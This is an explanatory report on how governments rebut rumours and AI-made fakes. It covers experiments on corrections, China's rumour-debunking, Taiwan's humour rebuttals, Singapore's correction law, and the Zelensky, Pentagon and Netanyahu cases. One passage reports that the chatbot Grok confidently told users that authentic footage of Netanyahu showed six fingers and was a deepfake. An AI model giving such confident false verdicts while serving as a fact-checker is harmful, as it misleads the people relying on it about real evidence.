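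*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), the labels cut belief in false posts by 27.6% on average and by 12.9% among people with low trust in fact-checkers. This fits the model's main prediction about trust, that corrections have less effect on people who trust the source less. Because the labels worked even on distrustful people, an agency that has lost much of the public's trust can still expect some benefit from its corrections.

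*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of message in the United States and Brazil. Some messages corrected election fraud claims and came from people speaking against their own side's interest, while others were advance warnings that explained election security. Tech Policy Press reports that both raised confidence in elections. In the United States, the advance warnings did better over time. The results for the corrections support the idea of the unexpected messenger, though the two kinds of message differed in more than who was speaking.

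Other findings fit the model less well. Republicans and Democrats say they trust the CDC to very different degrees, yet they reacted similarly to its new page on autism. Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn, whose experiments MediaPost describes, found that people distrusted journalists who corrected a claim more than those who confirmed one, even when they had already doubted the claim. A sceptic should normally think better of someone who agrees with them. This result fits the model only if people suspect from the start that anyone who issues a correction has an agenda. In the invented example above, which builds in that suspicion, the sceptic would rate the agency 68% likely to be honest if it had left the claim alone and 46% after the debunking.

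The model also assumes that the effect of each debunking never fades. In contrast, the effects of the COVID-19 corrections had mostly worn off within weeks, and reading them a second time added no lasting benefit. The model further assumes that everyone sees all five debunkings, but in practice the people who believe a claim are often the least likely to see the rebuttal.

The model's authorities also give no reasons. They either debunk a claim or do nothing, so observers can judge only by the authority's motives. A real correction can explain why the claim is false, and a reader who can check the explanation needs less trust in whoever wrote it. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that people put somewhat more trust in notes explaining why a post was misleading than in expert flags without explanations (0.63 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). An agency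 with a poor reputation would probably gain the most from showing its evidence.

In the model, the groups also start with the same opinion of the authority. This was roughly true of the CDC in early 2020 but is not now. Observers in the model assume that the authority knows how likely a claim is to be true, so they have almost no way to conclude that it made an honest mistake. An honest mistake was often the best explanation during the pandemic, when agencies revised their advice as evidence came in.

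Finally, debunking in the model never makes anyone believe a claim more. It could do so only if observers thought an authority might gain from spreading falsehoods in particular, because they would then take its denial as evidence for the claim. Some people reason this way about sources they distrust. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which participants believed a claim less after an unreliable source had asserted it. People whose government has issued denials that later proved false have some reason to take its denials as evidence for the claims denied.

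## Government rebuttals in China, Taiwan and Singapore

When a government answers rumours every week, people can judge each new denial by the earlier ones. China, Taiwan and Singapore all have standing systems for rebutting falsehoods. Chinese state bodies refute rumours on social media and sometimes announce a punishment for whoever spread them. Taiwanese ministries try to answer a rumour with a joke within two hours. Singapore's ministers can order people to attach the government's correction to their own posts. Researchers have tested Chinese rebuttals in several experiments and a Taiwanese rebuttal in at least one, but apparently they have not tested Singapore's.

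### Rumour-debunking on Weibo

On 1 January 2020, police in Wuhan announced that they had punished eight people for spreading false information about the pneumonia now known as COVID-19. The state news agency, Xinhua, repeated the story and added that health authorities had found no significant transmission between humans. *"Rumor-Debunking" as a Propaganda and Censorship Strategy in China* (Fang, 2022) begins with this episode.

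Chinese officials call rumour-debunking *piyao*. Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, runs a *piyao* account that has more than 2.3 million followers and mostly reposts rebuttals from other accounts. *In Punishment We Trust* (Chen and Lu, 2024) classified 2,938 COVID-19 posts that the account carried between December 2019 and August 2022. Government accounts, including those of many police departments, had written 61% of them, and news media 21%.

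The Weibo posts mainly answered claims by ordinary people, whereas Western fact-checkers mostly examine what politicians say. Everyday life, including food supplies during lockdowns, was the subject of 52% of the posts, and new infections or deaths were the subject of 32%. More than half gave no evidence, and 39% omitted the rumour's source. About a fifth reported a punishment. Police in Sichuan, for example, detained a man for four days for falsely claiming that three customers at a hotpot restaurant had the virus.

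Chen and Lu warn that the government sometimes rebuts information that is unwelcome rather than false. Chinese rules also limit private platforms to passing on news from the state and its media, so readers have few independent places to check a denial.

### What made a rebuttal credible

Chen and Lu then tested which features of a rebuttal people find convincing. In December 2022 and early January 2023, 493 Chinese internet users each read eight invented Weibo posts denying a rumour of new COVID-19 cases in the city of Lanzhou. The researchers varied six features of the posts at random to estimate the effect of each one separately, a design called a conjoint experiment. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable each post was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

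| Feature of the rebuttal | Change in credibility, in points |
|---|---|
| Reports a punishment for the person who spread the rumour | +0.54 |
| Gives evidence against the rumour | +0.30 |
| Gives details of the rumour | +0.25 |
| Has many likes, comments and reposts | +0.12 |
| Comes from local media, not the local government | −0.06 (not clear) |
| Shows only comments the account holder has selected | −0.09 (not clear) |

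Evidence helped, but most of the real posts had none. Chen and Lu suggest that officials avoid details because they might later have to correct them.

Announcing a punishment had the largest effect. Readers may assume that the police investigated before punishing anyone, or they may take the announcement as a sign of what they are allowed to say. They could react in either way even if the rumour were true. The Wuhan police also announced punishments, and the experiment suggests that this made their statement more believable.

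The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and most had degrees. They rated the rebuttal rather than the rumour, so the experiment does not show how much any feature reduced belief in the false claim.

A government rebuttal can reduce sharing without persuading people. *Wedging and Chilling* used an episode of online activism in China as a natural experiment, comparing posts from before and after the state's rebuttal. People shared much less information afterwards, especially dissenters. The rebuttal had split the critics and made their view look like a minority one, but it had not persuaded them.

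### Belief falls but trust does not return

People who read a false claim about a government may believe it, and they may also trust the government less. Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, measured both effects in two 2012 experiments with 631 and 799 Chinese internet users. Some participants read rumours that reflected badly on the government, some read the rumours with official rebuttals, and a control group read neither.

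One rumour claimed that, after a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou, a foreign victim's family received 30 million euros in compensation while each Chinese victim's family received 915,000 yuan, or about $145,000. The government replied that it had treated every victim the same. Huang reports in Good Authority, a political science website, that the rumour made people more inclined to think the government favours foreigners. The rebuttal reduced belief in the 30 million euro payment but did not convince people that the government treats Chinese and foreign citizens equally.

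This is probably because the rumour expressed a grievance people already had. Someone who thinks the state undervalues its citizens can stop believing one rumour and still hold that opinion. Communist Party members believed such rumours almost as readily as everyone else, so the problem was not limited to the government's opponents.

Huang found that two kinds of rebuttal did restore trust. One gave detailed, vivid proof that the rumour was wrong. The other came from a well-known person whom the public saw as independent, such as an outspoken critic of the government. Both are hard to arrange, because rumours tend to form around events whose facts nobody can establish conclusively, and a critic who often defends the government soon stops looking independent.

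### When the denial is false

Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in late 2019 about a disease resembling SARS. The authorities reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and a few months later, after he had died of COVID-19, they declared him a martyr. Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, studied how such reversals affect trust, using car registration policy as their subject.

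Big Think's *Study* describes an experiment in China in which one group read a rumour about the policy, a second also read the government's denial, and a third read both and learned that the rumour had turned out to be true. The denial lowered belief in the rumour. Learning the truth raised that belief again, reduced belief in the denial and made people slightly less satisfied with the government.

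Three weeks later, the researchers showed a new rumour and a new denial to the third group and to new recruits, who had not seen the first denial exposed as false. The returning participants were much less likely to believe the new denial and were less satisfied with the government. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since people who agree to a second survey are not quite like new recruits. The second denial was also similar to the first, so the loss of credibility may not extend to unrelated subjects.

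Even so, the loss lasted for at least three weeks, whereas much of the benefit of the COVID-19 vaccine corrections had faded after two. People probably remember an exposed false denial better than an accurate correction. An agency that calls an authentic recording an AI fake could suffer the same loss, and the temptation to do so grows as fakes become common.

### Taiwan's two-hour rule

Taiwan's government can't suppress rumours as China's does, so it competes with them for attention. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (foreign information manipulation and interference), by the Taiwanese research group IORG, dates the cabinet's first public task force on disinformation to 2018. Ministries and local governments answer rumours in their own fields. In 2019 the cabinet also arranged a free rebuttal page in the news feed of LINE, a messaging app, according to the Taipei Times (2019). The cabinet's spokeswoman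 admitted that government news releases had been poor and promised shorter headlines and relevant pictures.

The practice became famous during the pandemic. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, called it "humor over rumor". Within two hours of a rumour starting to trend, the government published two pictures, each with fewer than 200 characters of text, meant to spread further than the rumour. Each ministry had a five-person team for this, which Tang compared to a stand-up comedian's team, and the usual response time later fell to one hour. Quartz's *Taiwan is using humor to quash coronavirus fake news* reports that agencies also hired professional comedians.

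Tang argues that someone who sees a conspiracy theory and a funny correction on the same day will, after a night's sleep, associate the subject with amusement more than with outrage. No published trial seems to have tested this on the government's posts. The emphasis on speed has better support, since earlier experiments found that corrections work less well when they come late. Taiwan's low infection rate in 2020 is weak evidence that the jokes worked, because the government was also controlling its borders and enforcing quarantine.

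The number of rumours is a harder problem. Taiwan's National Security Bureau told legislators in 2024 that it was identifying 20,000 to 30,000 false posts a month, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. It passed 5,000 to 6,000 a week to the cabinet and the National Security Council, which decided whether to respond. Many of those posts presumably repeated the same claims, but five-person teams can answer only a small share.

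Independent fact-checkers handle some of the remaining rumours. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *When Rumors Spread Before the Holidays* describes an emergency drill that Taiwanese fact-checking groups ran in early 2026, before the Lunar New Year holiday, when health rumours usually increase. The groups published seven reports on rumours about hantavirus, a disease that rodents carry. Ho and Chen list one rumour that cited Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control as saying that two in every four rats in a Taipei district were infected. A ministry's joke is less useful against a rumour that uses an official agency's name, because readers first have to work out which message is real.

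### A rebuttal from Taiwan's foreign ministry

Bauer and Wilson (2022), in *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, tested a real rebuttal from Taiwan's foreign ministry, an ordinary statement without humour. A former opposition legislator had posted a rumour on Facebook that President Tsai Ing-wen's government planned to lease Taiping Island, in the South China Sea, to the US military. The ministry called the story a complete fabrication.

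In December 2019 the researchers randomly divided 561 Taiwanese citizens into three groups. One read only the rumour, one read the rumour and the rebuttal, and a control group read neither. The rebuttal lowered the story's credibility by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among supporters of the opposition camp, which favours closer ties with China, credibility fell by a statistically significant 1.13 points. Among supporters of the governing camp it did not fall, perhaps because many had never believed the story.

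This is the opposite of what we would expect if people dismissed denials from the party they oppose. But the opposition group was small, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from any single comparison.

The rebuttal had a clearer effect on political attitudes. Compared with the rumour alone, it raised approval of the governing party by 0.37 points and lowered approval of the main opposition party by 0.34, both on seven-point scales. It also raised support for Taiwanese independence by 0.36 points on a six-point scale. Only this last result remained statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing many outcomes. Neither the rumour nor the rebuttal mentioned China, but Bauer and Wilson think readers saw the rumour as Chinese interference and reacted against it.

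They conclude that rebuttals are a powerful tool for Taiwan's government. This would also explain why an opposition party might distrust rebuttals, since a correction can help the party in power even if it hardly changes belief. During the 2020 election campaign, the opposition Kuomintang argued that a new law against foreign interference would be used against political opponents. A broader bill to regulate online platforms failed in 2022, according to a minister interviewed in Japan Fact-check Center's *Taiwan Minister Warns of Disinformation from China*. Taiwan does have rules on AI-generated images and videos during elections.

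### Compulsory corrections in Singapore

Singapore relies on the 2019 Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA). Under this law, a minister who decides that someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and that acting is in the public interest, can issue a correction direction. The recipient must post a notice that says the statement is false, links to the facts, or does both. The original post stays up unchanged.

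If that isn't enough, a minister can issue a targeted correction direction, which makes the platform show the notice to everyone who saw the falsehood there. A general correction direction makes platforms, newspapers or broadcasters show it to all their users in Singapore. By 1 July 2026 ministers had issued 146 correction directions, 39 targeted ones and 5 general ones, in 92 cases, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). They had never used their powers to make someone take down a falsehood or make a platform disable access to it, though they had ordered internet providers to block sites five times.

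In one case, the comedian Sammy Obeid posted on Facebook, Instagram and X on 27 August 2025 that Singapore's media regulator had asked for edits to his script and told him to "completely remove" parts of it. Five days later, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, ordered him to post a correction. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) said that the regulator had never discussed the script with him (MDDI's *Issuance Of Correction Direction* (2025)). Obeid did not comply, so Teo ordered Meta and X to show the correction to every user in Singapore who had seen the posts or would see them later (MDDI's *Minister for Digital Development and Information instructs POFMA Office*).

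A targeted direction gets the correction to the people who saw the falsehood, but there seems to be no published trial of whether the notices change their minds. The POFMA Office counts directions but doesn't measure beliefs. A notice can consist of only a statement that a claim is false and a link, so readers who don't follow the link never see the reasons. The vaccine labels tested in the United States were similarly brief and had a small effect.

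### AI-made videos about the prime minister

In January 2026, YouTube videos claimed that the resignation of Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was inevitable. They were part of a batch of nearly 300 AI-made videos, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026). An opposition member of parliament asked why the government had not issued a correction direction.

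In its reply, MDDI (2026) said that people in Singapore would clearly recognise the stories as made up, and that YouTube had already removed most of the videos it knew of under its own rules. Similar videos had since reappeared. MDDI urged people to check official sources.

The first reason is a claim about what viewers believe. In May another opposition member, Sylvia Lim, asked whether the government tested videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they were obviously fake. MDDI answered that the law covers deepfakes and that officials weigh several factors in each case, but did not mention any testing. Neither reply cited a case in which ministers had used POFMA against an AI-made falsehood.

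POFMA's main tool, the correction direction, is poorly suited to mass-produced videos. It works best on an identifiable person with a reason to obey, but the accounts behind these videos are often anonymous, and their owners can open new ones. POFMA also provides a power for such cases, the account restriction direction, which orders a platform to stop bots or inauthentic accounts from reaching people in Singapore. No minister had used it by 1 July 2026.

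The volume of AI-generated falsehoods has kept growing. In July 2026, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported that about 500 videos had made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and drawn more than three million views. Many used AI-generated presenters. Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*, reported that the government had blocked 14 posts, mainly in Chinese, suggesting that Indians were overrunning the country. The authorities and platforms have mostly removed or blocked such material, so there is little evidence yet of how well an official correction would work against it.

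### The state as judge of claims about itself

The main objection to POFMA is that ministers decide whether statements about their own government are true. The law was first used in November 2019, when the finance minister issued an order against Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had questioned the independence of the two main state investment companies. Sim and Jaipragas, in *Singapore invokes fake news law*, report that Bowyer complied and said it was fair for readers to have both points of view. Obeid's posts were also about a state body. Critics say the law is used mostly against politicians, independent media and activists.

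The Online Citizen, which has published that criticism, is the most obvious example. The news site and its affiliated pages have received 24 correction directions, about one in six of the total. A direction in March 2026 concerned an article on the appointment of the Attorney-General, according to the law ministry's release *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026). This time the correction had to appear in *The Straits Times*, a national newspaper, as well as online. MDDI justified this by arguing that falsehoods spread more widely than facts and reach people offline who never saw the original.

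The government replies that the courts have the final say. A recipient can ask the minister to cancel or change a direction and, if the minister refuses, appeal to the High Court. By June 2024 ministers had received 14 requests to cancel a direction and granted one, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*. The Online Citizen challenged three of the directions it received in court and lost each time, MDDI says. The government can also point out that a correction leaves the disputed post in place, so readers can compare the two versions, which they cannot do when Chinese censors delete a post.

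The courts are a real safeguard, and China's system has nothing comparable. But the low success rate is limited evidence that the directions are accurate, because it could also mean that few recipients have the money and patience to fight one. The 14 requests also went to ministers reviewing government decisions, not to independent judges.

The objection matters for persuasion as well as free speech, because readers know that a government has a motive to deny damaging claims about itself, true or false. A court ruling could provide the kind of independent support that helped in Huang's experiments, but few people who see a correction notice will hear about the ruling.

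### Which readers cynicism affects

Zhang, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Social Media Misinformation Wars*, tested how public health institutions should present their rebuttals. They ran preregistered experiments, with plans recorded before data collection, on 2,769 people in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the United States. They varied how a message reached people on social media, how it framed the issue and what social cues surrounded it. They also measured political cynicism, a general distrust of politicians and their motives, and belief in conspiracy theories.

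Sponsored messages did better than messages recommended by AI, so paying openly for reach may hurt an agency less than it might fear. Messages with a causal framing backfired among politically cynical people in Hong Kong and the Netherlands, though the researchers did not report the same reaction in the United States. The backfire complicates the usual advice to explain and not just deny, since cynical readers may take an agency's account of causes as an attempt to shift blame.

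Americans who were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories thought better of both a message and its source when peers shared the message. For this group, an agency may do better to give its supporters messages to share than to post more itself.

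## Official responses to rumours about Zelensky, the Pentagon and Netanyahu

Singapore's ministers did not correct the AI-made videos about their prime minister, partly because they thought viewers would recognise the stories as invented. Officials did respond in three better-known cases: a fake video of Ukraine's President Zelensky surrendering, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, and a rumour that Israel's Prime Minister Netanyahu was dead. The first two soon faded. The Netanyahu rumour lasted more than a week, even though the official footage that contradicted it was authentic.

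### The surrender video, March 2022

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications warned on Facebook that Ukrainians might see President Volodymyr Zelensky announce a surrender on television. It said the video would be a deepfake meant to cause panic and trick the troops into giving up. Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site, reproduces the text. Ukraine's military intelligence released a video about such fakes the same month, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022).

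On 16 March 2022, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran a surrender message in Zelensky's name along the bottom of the screen. A deepfake of Zelensky also appeared briefly on the channel's website. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, found from the file's metadata that the video was created two hours before a pro-Kremlin channel posted it on Telegram.

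Ukraine 24 announced on Facebook that hackers were responsible and reminded viewers that it had warned them repeatedly, as Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) records. Zelensky replied in a video the same day, calling the messages a childish provocation. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the deepfake, while accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, spread it further.

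Viewers quickly noticed that Zelensky's accent was wrong and that his head did not fit his neck. The fake was less convincing than those described in the Ukrainian warning, which nobody could tell from real videos. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video evidence, told reporters that the early warning and quick reply had helped to slow the fake's spread in the West.

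That is plausible, because only two weeks separated the warning from the fake, and some advance warnings have worked for a month in experiments. But there was no unwarned group to compare with, and such a clumsy fake might have failed anyway. Some Russian commenters also did not accept the denial, and supposed that Zelensky had posted the surrender in desperation and then changed his mind.

### The Pentagon photograph, May 2023

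On the morning of 22 May 2023, a Twitter user wrote of "initial reports of a large explosion" near the Pentagon and posted a picture, probably generated by AI, of black smoke beside an office building.

*Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked* (Kertscher, 2023) reports that, eleven minutes after posting, the same user wrote that there seemed to be no evidence of an attack and that the photo looked fake. Local authorities denied the report within 20 minutes. The Arlington County Fire Department tweeted just before 10:30 a.m. that there was no explosion or incident at or near the Pentagon.

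By then, accounts that looked more authoritative had shared the picture. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* reports that they included the real account of RT, a Kremlin-linked Russian news service, and a fake Bloomberg News account. The fake account had a blue check mark, which Twitter had once given only to accounts whose owners it had verified, but which anyone could get by 2023 by paying for a subscription. The main stock market indices dipped briefly, then recovered.

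The official denial may not have been the main reason for the recovery. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, pointed out that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted images or eyewitness accounts. Traders could notice the lack of other posts without hearing from the fire department, and the original poster issued a retraction at about the same time.

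The falsehood also kept circulating for a while after it was corrected. The next day, the narrator of a Facebook video began by exclaiming that the Pentagon was under attack. He admitted less than a minute in that it was a hoax, but anyone who stopped watching before then would have missed that.

### The prime minister's videos, March 2026

In the second week of the US-Israeli war against Iran, social media users began to claim that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. Tuquero (2026) reconstructed how the rumour grew. On 9 March, posts claimed that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. On 11 March, Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and a video that was probably AI-made showed a man resembling him lying on rubble. The next day, the US Treasury secretary broke off a television interview because the president wanted to see him, and a post that drew 8.3 million views presented this as evidence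 that Netanyahu had died.

Netanyahu held his first press conference of the war on 12 March, by video link. People then shared a blurry still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Image generators were known for getting hands wrong, so some viewers concluded that the footage was synthetic and that Netanyahu was dead. His office released more footage, but each new video prompted new objections.

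| Official footage | What sceptics pointed to | What checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Press conference, 12 March | A sixth finger on the right hand | Five fingers on each hand throughout; the "sixth" was part of the palm |
| Visit to a café, 15 March | Coffee that didn't spill, and a till that seemed to show the year 2024 | The till showed 2026; the café posted its own photographs of the visit |
| Meeting people outdoors, 16 March | A ring that vanished in some frames | Probably a side effect of video compression |

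The six-finger claim about Netanyahu was simple to check because the full recording was public and anyone could look at his hand in other frames (Tuquero, 2026, *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*). The café video received much closer study. WITNESS passed it to three independent teams, who tested it for face-swapping, altered lip movements and unnatural motion. None found significant evidence of manipulation, according to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026). A detection company co-founded by the forensics expert Hany Farid reached the same conclusion. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed the café and outdoor videos, though they confirmed the date on the till.

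Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users the opposite. On 13 March it wrote that the hand "clearly shows six fingers", and two days later it described the café video as a deepfake of an event that had never happened. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* reproduces the second post. Community Notes, which X's users write and rate, also labelled authentic footage as fake. Other research had found that people trusted such notes more than expert flags without explanations.

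Grok's posts were unusual among AI-generated falsehoods because they were about the official channel's own evidence and came from a chatbot people were using to check facts. Anyone who asked Grok whether to believe the prime minister's office got a confident but wrong answer.

On 17 March Netanyahu posted another video, in which the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, said the president had sent him to make sure the prime minister was all right. Netanyahu held up his hands again and said they had five fingers each.

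### Counting posts and counting believers

Nobody knows how many people believed any of these three falsehoods. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to a monitoring tool that Tuquero cites. That figure may include jokes, rebuttals and repeated posts from the same account. It does not show who read the posts or where they lived, so it is a particularly poor guide to what Israelis thought.

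View counts are no better a measure of persuasion. KHOU, a Houston television station, reported that versions of the Zelensky fake drew hundreds of thousands of views but got little traction. Many viewers probably watched it to laugh at it.

Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him, but the posts show only that each new video attracted fresh objections. People who were satisfied by the café video had much less reason to post than people who still doubted it, so the reaction could have looked much the same whether the video convinced nine viewers in ten or one in ten. A short daily poll would have been far more informative, but none seems to have been published.

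The apparent successes call for the same caution. Ukraine's army went on fighting, so the surrender video failed in its main purpose, but it may have briefly frightened some viewers. The dip in share prices shows only that some traders sold. They may have believed the explosion was real, thought it possible, or expected others to sell.

### Why one rumour outlasted the denials

The Pentagon rumour was the easiest to check. The building is in a busy suburb of Washington, so a large explosion there would have produced many witnesses within minutes. People did not need to trust the fire department, which had little to gain from hiding a fire that anyone nearby could see.

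Zelensky had an interest in denying that he had surrendered, but his denial was unusually strong evidence because the rumour was about his own decision. He said on camera that he would not surrender, and his army went on fighting, which left little room for doubt. Viewers only had to decide whether his video was more authentic than the earlier one, which was visibly bad.

People who believed Netanyahu was dead could explain away any evidence against the rumour, because his government would have had a motive to hide his death during a war and AI seemed to provide the means. The formal model of debunking, in which people ask what an authority would have done if the claim were true, helps to explain why the footage could fail to persuade.

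Suppose someone thinks a rumour that the prime minister is dead is 20% likely to be true, and that a living prime minister would release a café video 90% of the time. If they think a dead prime minister's office could produce an equally convincing video only 5% of the time, seeing the video lowers their belief in the rumour to about 1.4%. If they think the office could do so 90% of the time, their belief should stay at 20%, because the video is equally likely either way. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a widespread belief in perfect fakes can make authentic footage useless as evidence, even to someone who reasons carefully.

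Many people weren't reasoning that carefully. Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime information, told Chowdhury that when users learned the finger claim was wrong, they moved on to the next supposed clue without reconsidering the rest. Gregory said that people mistake compression errors and optical illusions for signs of AI. He also said that AI still can't fabricate just any scenario in any real place convincingly and with full consistency, so the 90% in the example would have been far too high.

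More footage from the same office was therefore weak evidence against the rumour. Evidence from people outside the office's control was stronger, such as the café's own photographs, or earlier pictures of the interior that matched the beams and shelves in the video. Huckabee's visit was somewhere in between, because he represented Israel's ally in the war.

Distrust of both sides' propaganda made all this worse. The security firm Cyabra found that Iran had used tens of thousands of fake accounts to spread deepfakes, which drew more than 145 million views within days. Viewers who see so many fakes may conclude that nothing from either side is worth believing, including real footage that the opposing government publishes.

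In each case, someone also faked or hijacked a source that people would normally use to check a claim. Hackers put Zelensky's fake surrender on a real news channel. In the Pentagon case, an impostor with a blue check mark used Bloomberg's name. On 13 March 2026 an X account called "The Kremlin" posted a screenshot of a supposed statement from Netanyahu's office, which said that rumours about his status were unconfirmed, that efforts to contact him were under way, and that citizens should rely on verified updates. No news organisation reported such a post, and every copy traced back to a single screenshot.

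Snopes advised readers who doubted the Zelensky video to check whether it was on his official pages. That was good advice in 2022, because the fake never appeared there. It would not have helped anyone who suspected those pages of publishing fakes.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing authentic evidence as fake, which can work because the public knows that convincing fakes exist. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials. A commander confronted with a recording of an unlawful order can say that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges reject the claim, it may delay the trial and force the prosecution into a costly dispute between experts.

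In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno tested whether the tactic helps politicians. Williamson summarises the experiments in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician either said that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed opponents for a smear. A control group saw no response.

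Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped the politician keep support when participants had read about the scandal as text. In one experiment, 44% of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read a claim of misinformation. The claim also swayed supporters of the other party. It worked better than apologising but only slightly better than a plain denial, so much of the benefit may come from simply denying the story. It did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal.

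When participants watched the scandal on video, the claim usually failed, with one exception in the fourth experiment. This suggests that people still trusted real footage somewhat at the time. But the experiments ended before realistic video generators became widely available, and a claim that a video is fake is more plausible now.

In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel's *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* reported a liar's dividend for video too. The study showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among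 those who read the apology. The effect was large, at roughly d = 1.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Schiff and her colleagues compared false claims about videos with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so part of the gap is probably a penalty for confessing. Grohmann's team also found that only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points) was explained by a stronger belief that the clip was fake, which supports this interpretation.

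The deepfake claim did shift that belief, though. On a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, the average rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one politician and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. Even people who had just read the first politician's apology were, on average, undecided about whether the authentic video was real.

A Dutch experiment is more relevant to official channels because it used an authentic European Commission video. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 people the video, in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, spoke about climate policy. The Commission's name did not appear. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check that called the video either inaccurate or a deepfake made by the "climate lobby". Others saw no fact-check, or saw one only three days later.

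Both false fact-checks lowered the video's credibility, and the effect lasted at least three days. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check and 3.78 with the deepfake accusation. Readers found the accusation less credible than the milder charge of inaccuracy, but it still made them doubt the video. It did not change their support for the policy.

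These results are noisy. Two groups that had seen identical material in the first round differed significantly in how credible they found the video. The deepfake accusation also lowered credibility significantly relative to only two of the three groups that had not yet seen a fact-check. A modest effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

Fact-checking false claims of fakery seems to help. In a test by Schiff and her colleagues, a politician's false claim won no extra support from participants who also read a statement debunking it. Snopes and PolitiFact checked the six-finger claim just as promptly, but many people who saw the claim on X would have missed their articles and seen Grok's answer instead.

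### Warnings can also feed the doubt

In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022, in English, German and French, that mentioned deepfakes alongside Ukraine, Zelensky or Vladimir Putin. Users called real media fake in 60 of the tweets and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. In another 85, people said that fear of deepfakes had undermined their trust in footage from the war.

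Some of the exchanges closely resemble the Netanyahu episode, which came four years later. In one authentic video, a compression error made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone, and users concluded that he was ill or in hiding. The tweets also show that Ukraine's warnings reached people, since in 36 of them users treated news of the surrender video as something they had expected.

Twomey and colleagues conclude that raising awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in legitimate videos. They cite an experiment in which training made people better at spotting deepfakes but 9% worse at recognising real media. The tweets can't establish that official warnings caused the doubt, since people were also learning about deepfakes from journalists, films and the fakes themselves. The search also picked up only tweets that used the word "deepfake", so it missed people who simply accepted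 what they saw.

Ukraine's 2 March warning at least described a specific lie, a surrender, and gave people a reason to reject it. A general announcement that any video could be fake would not do this, and it would help anyone who wants to dismiss a real one. Agencies would probably do better to issue specific warnings.

### When governments make the fakes

Ukraine also published synthetic footage. Early in the invasion, its defence ministry tweeted a video game clip of a Ukrainian fighter jet. The government later released a computer-generated film of Paris under bombardment, to make Europeans imagine the war at home. In April 2022 it worked with Reface, a Ukrainian AI company, on a deepfake of Putin walking through Mariupol and describing Russian war crimes.

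The video game clip misled people. The title of the Putin film made clear that it was imaginary, but even openly artificial films can reduce a government's credibility. In 15 of the tweets that Twomey and colleagues collected, users who had seen the computer-generated videos expressed distrust of other Ukrainian material, including evidence about the airliner shot down over the country in 2014. Fifteen tweets are too few to measure an effect on public opinion, but the doubt is understandable because the films showed that the government could produce convincing fakes.

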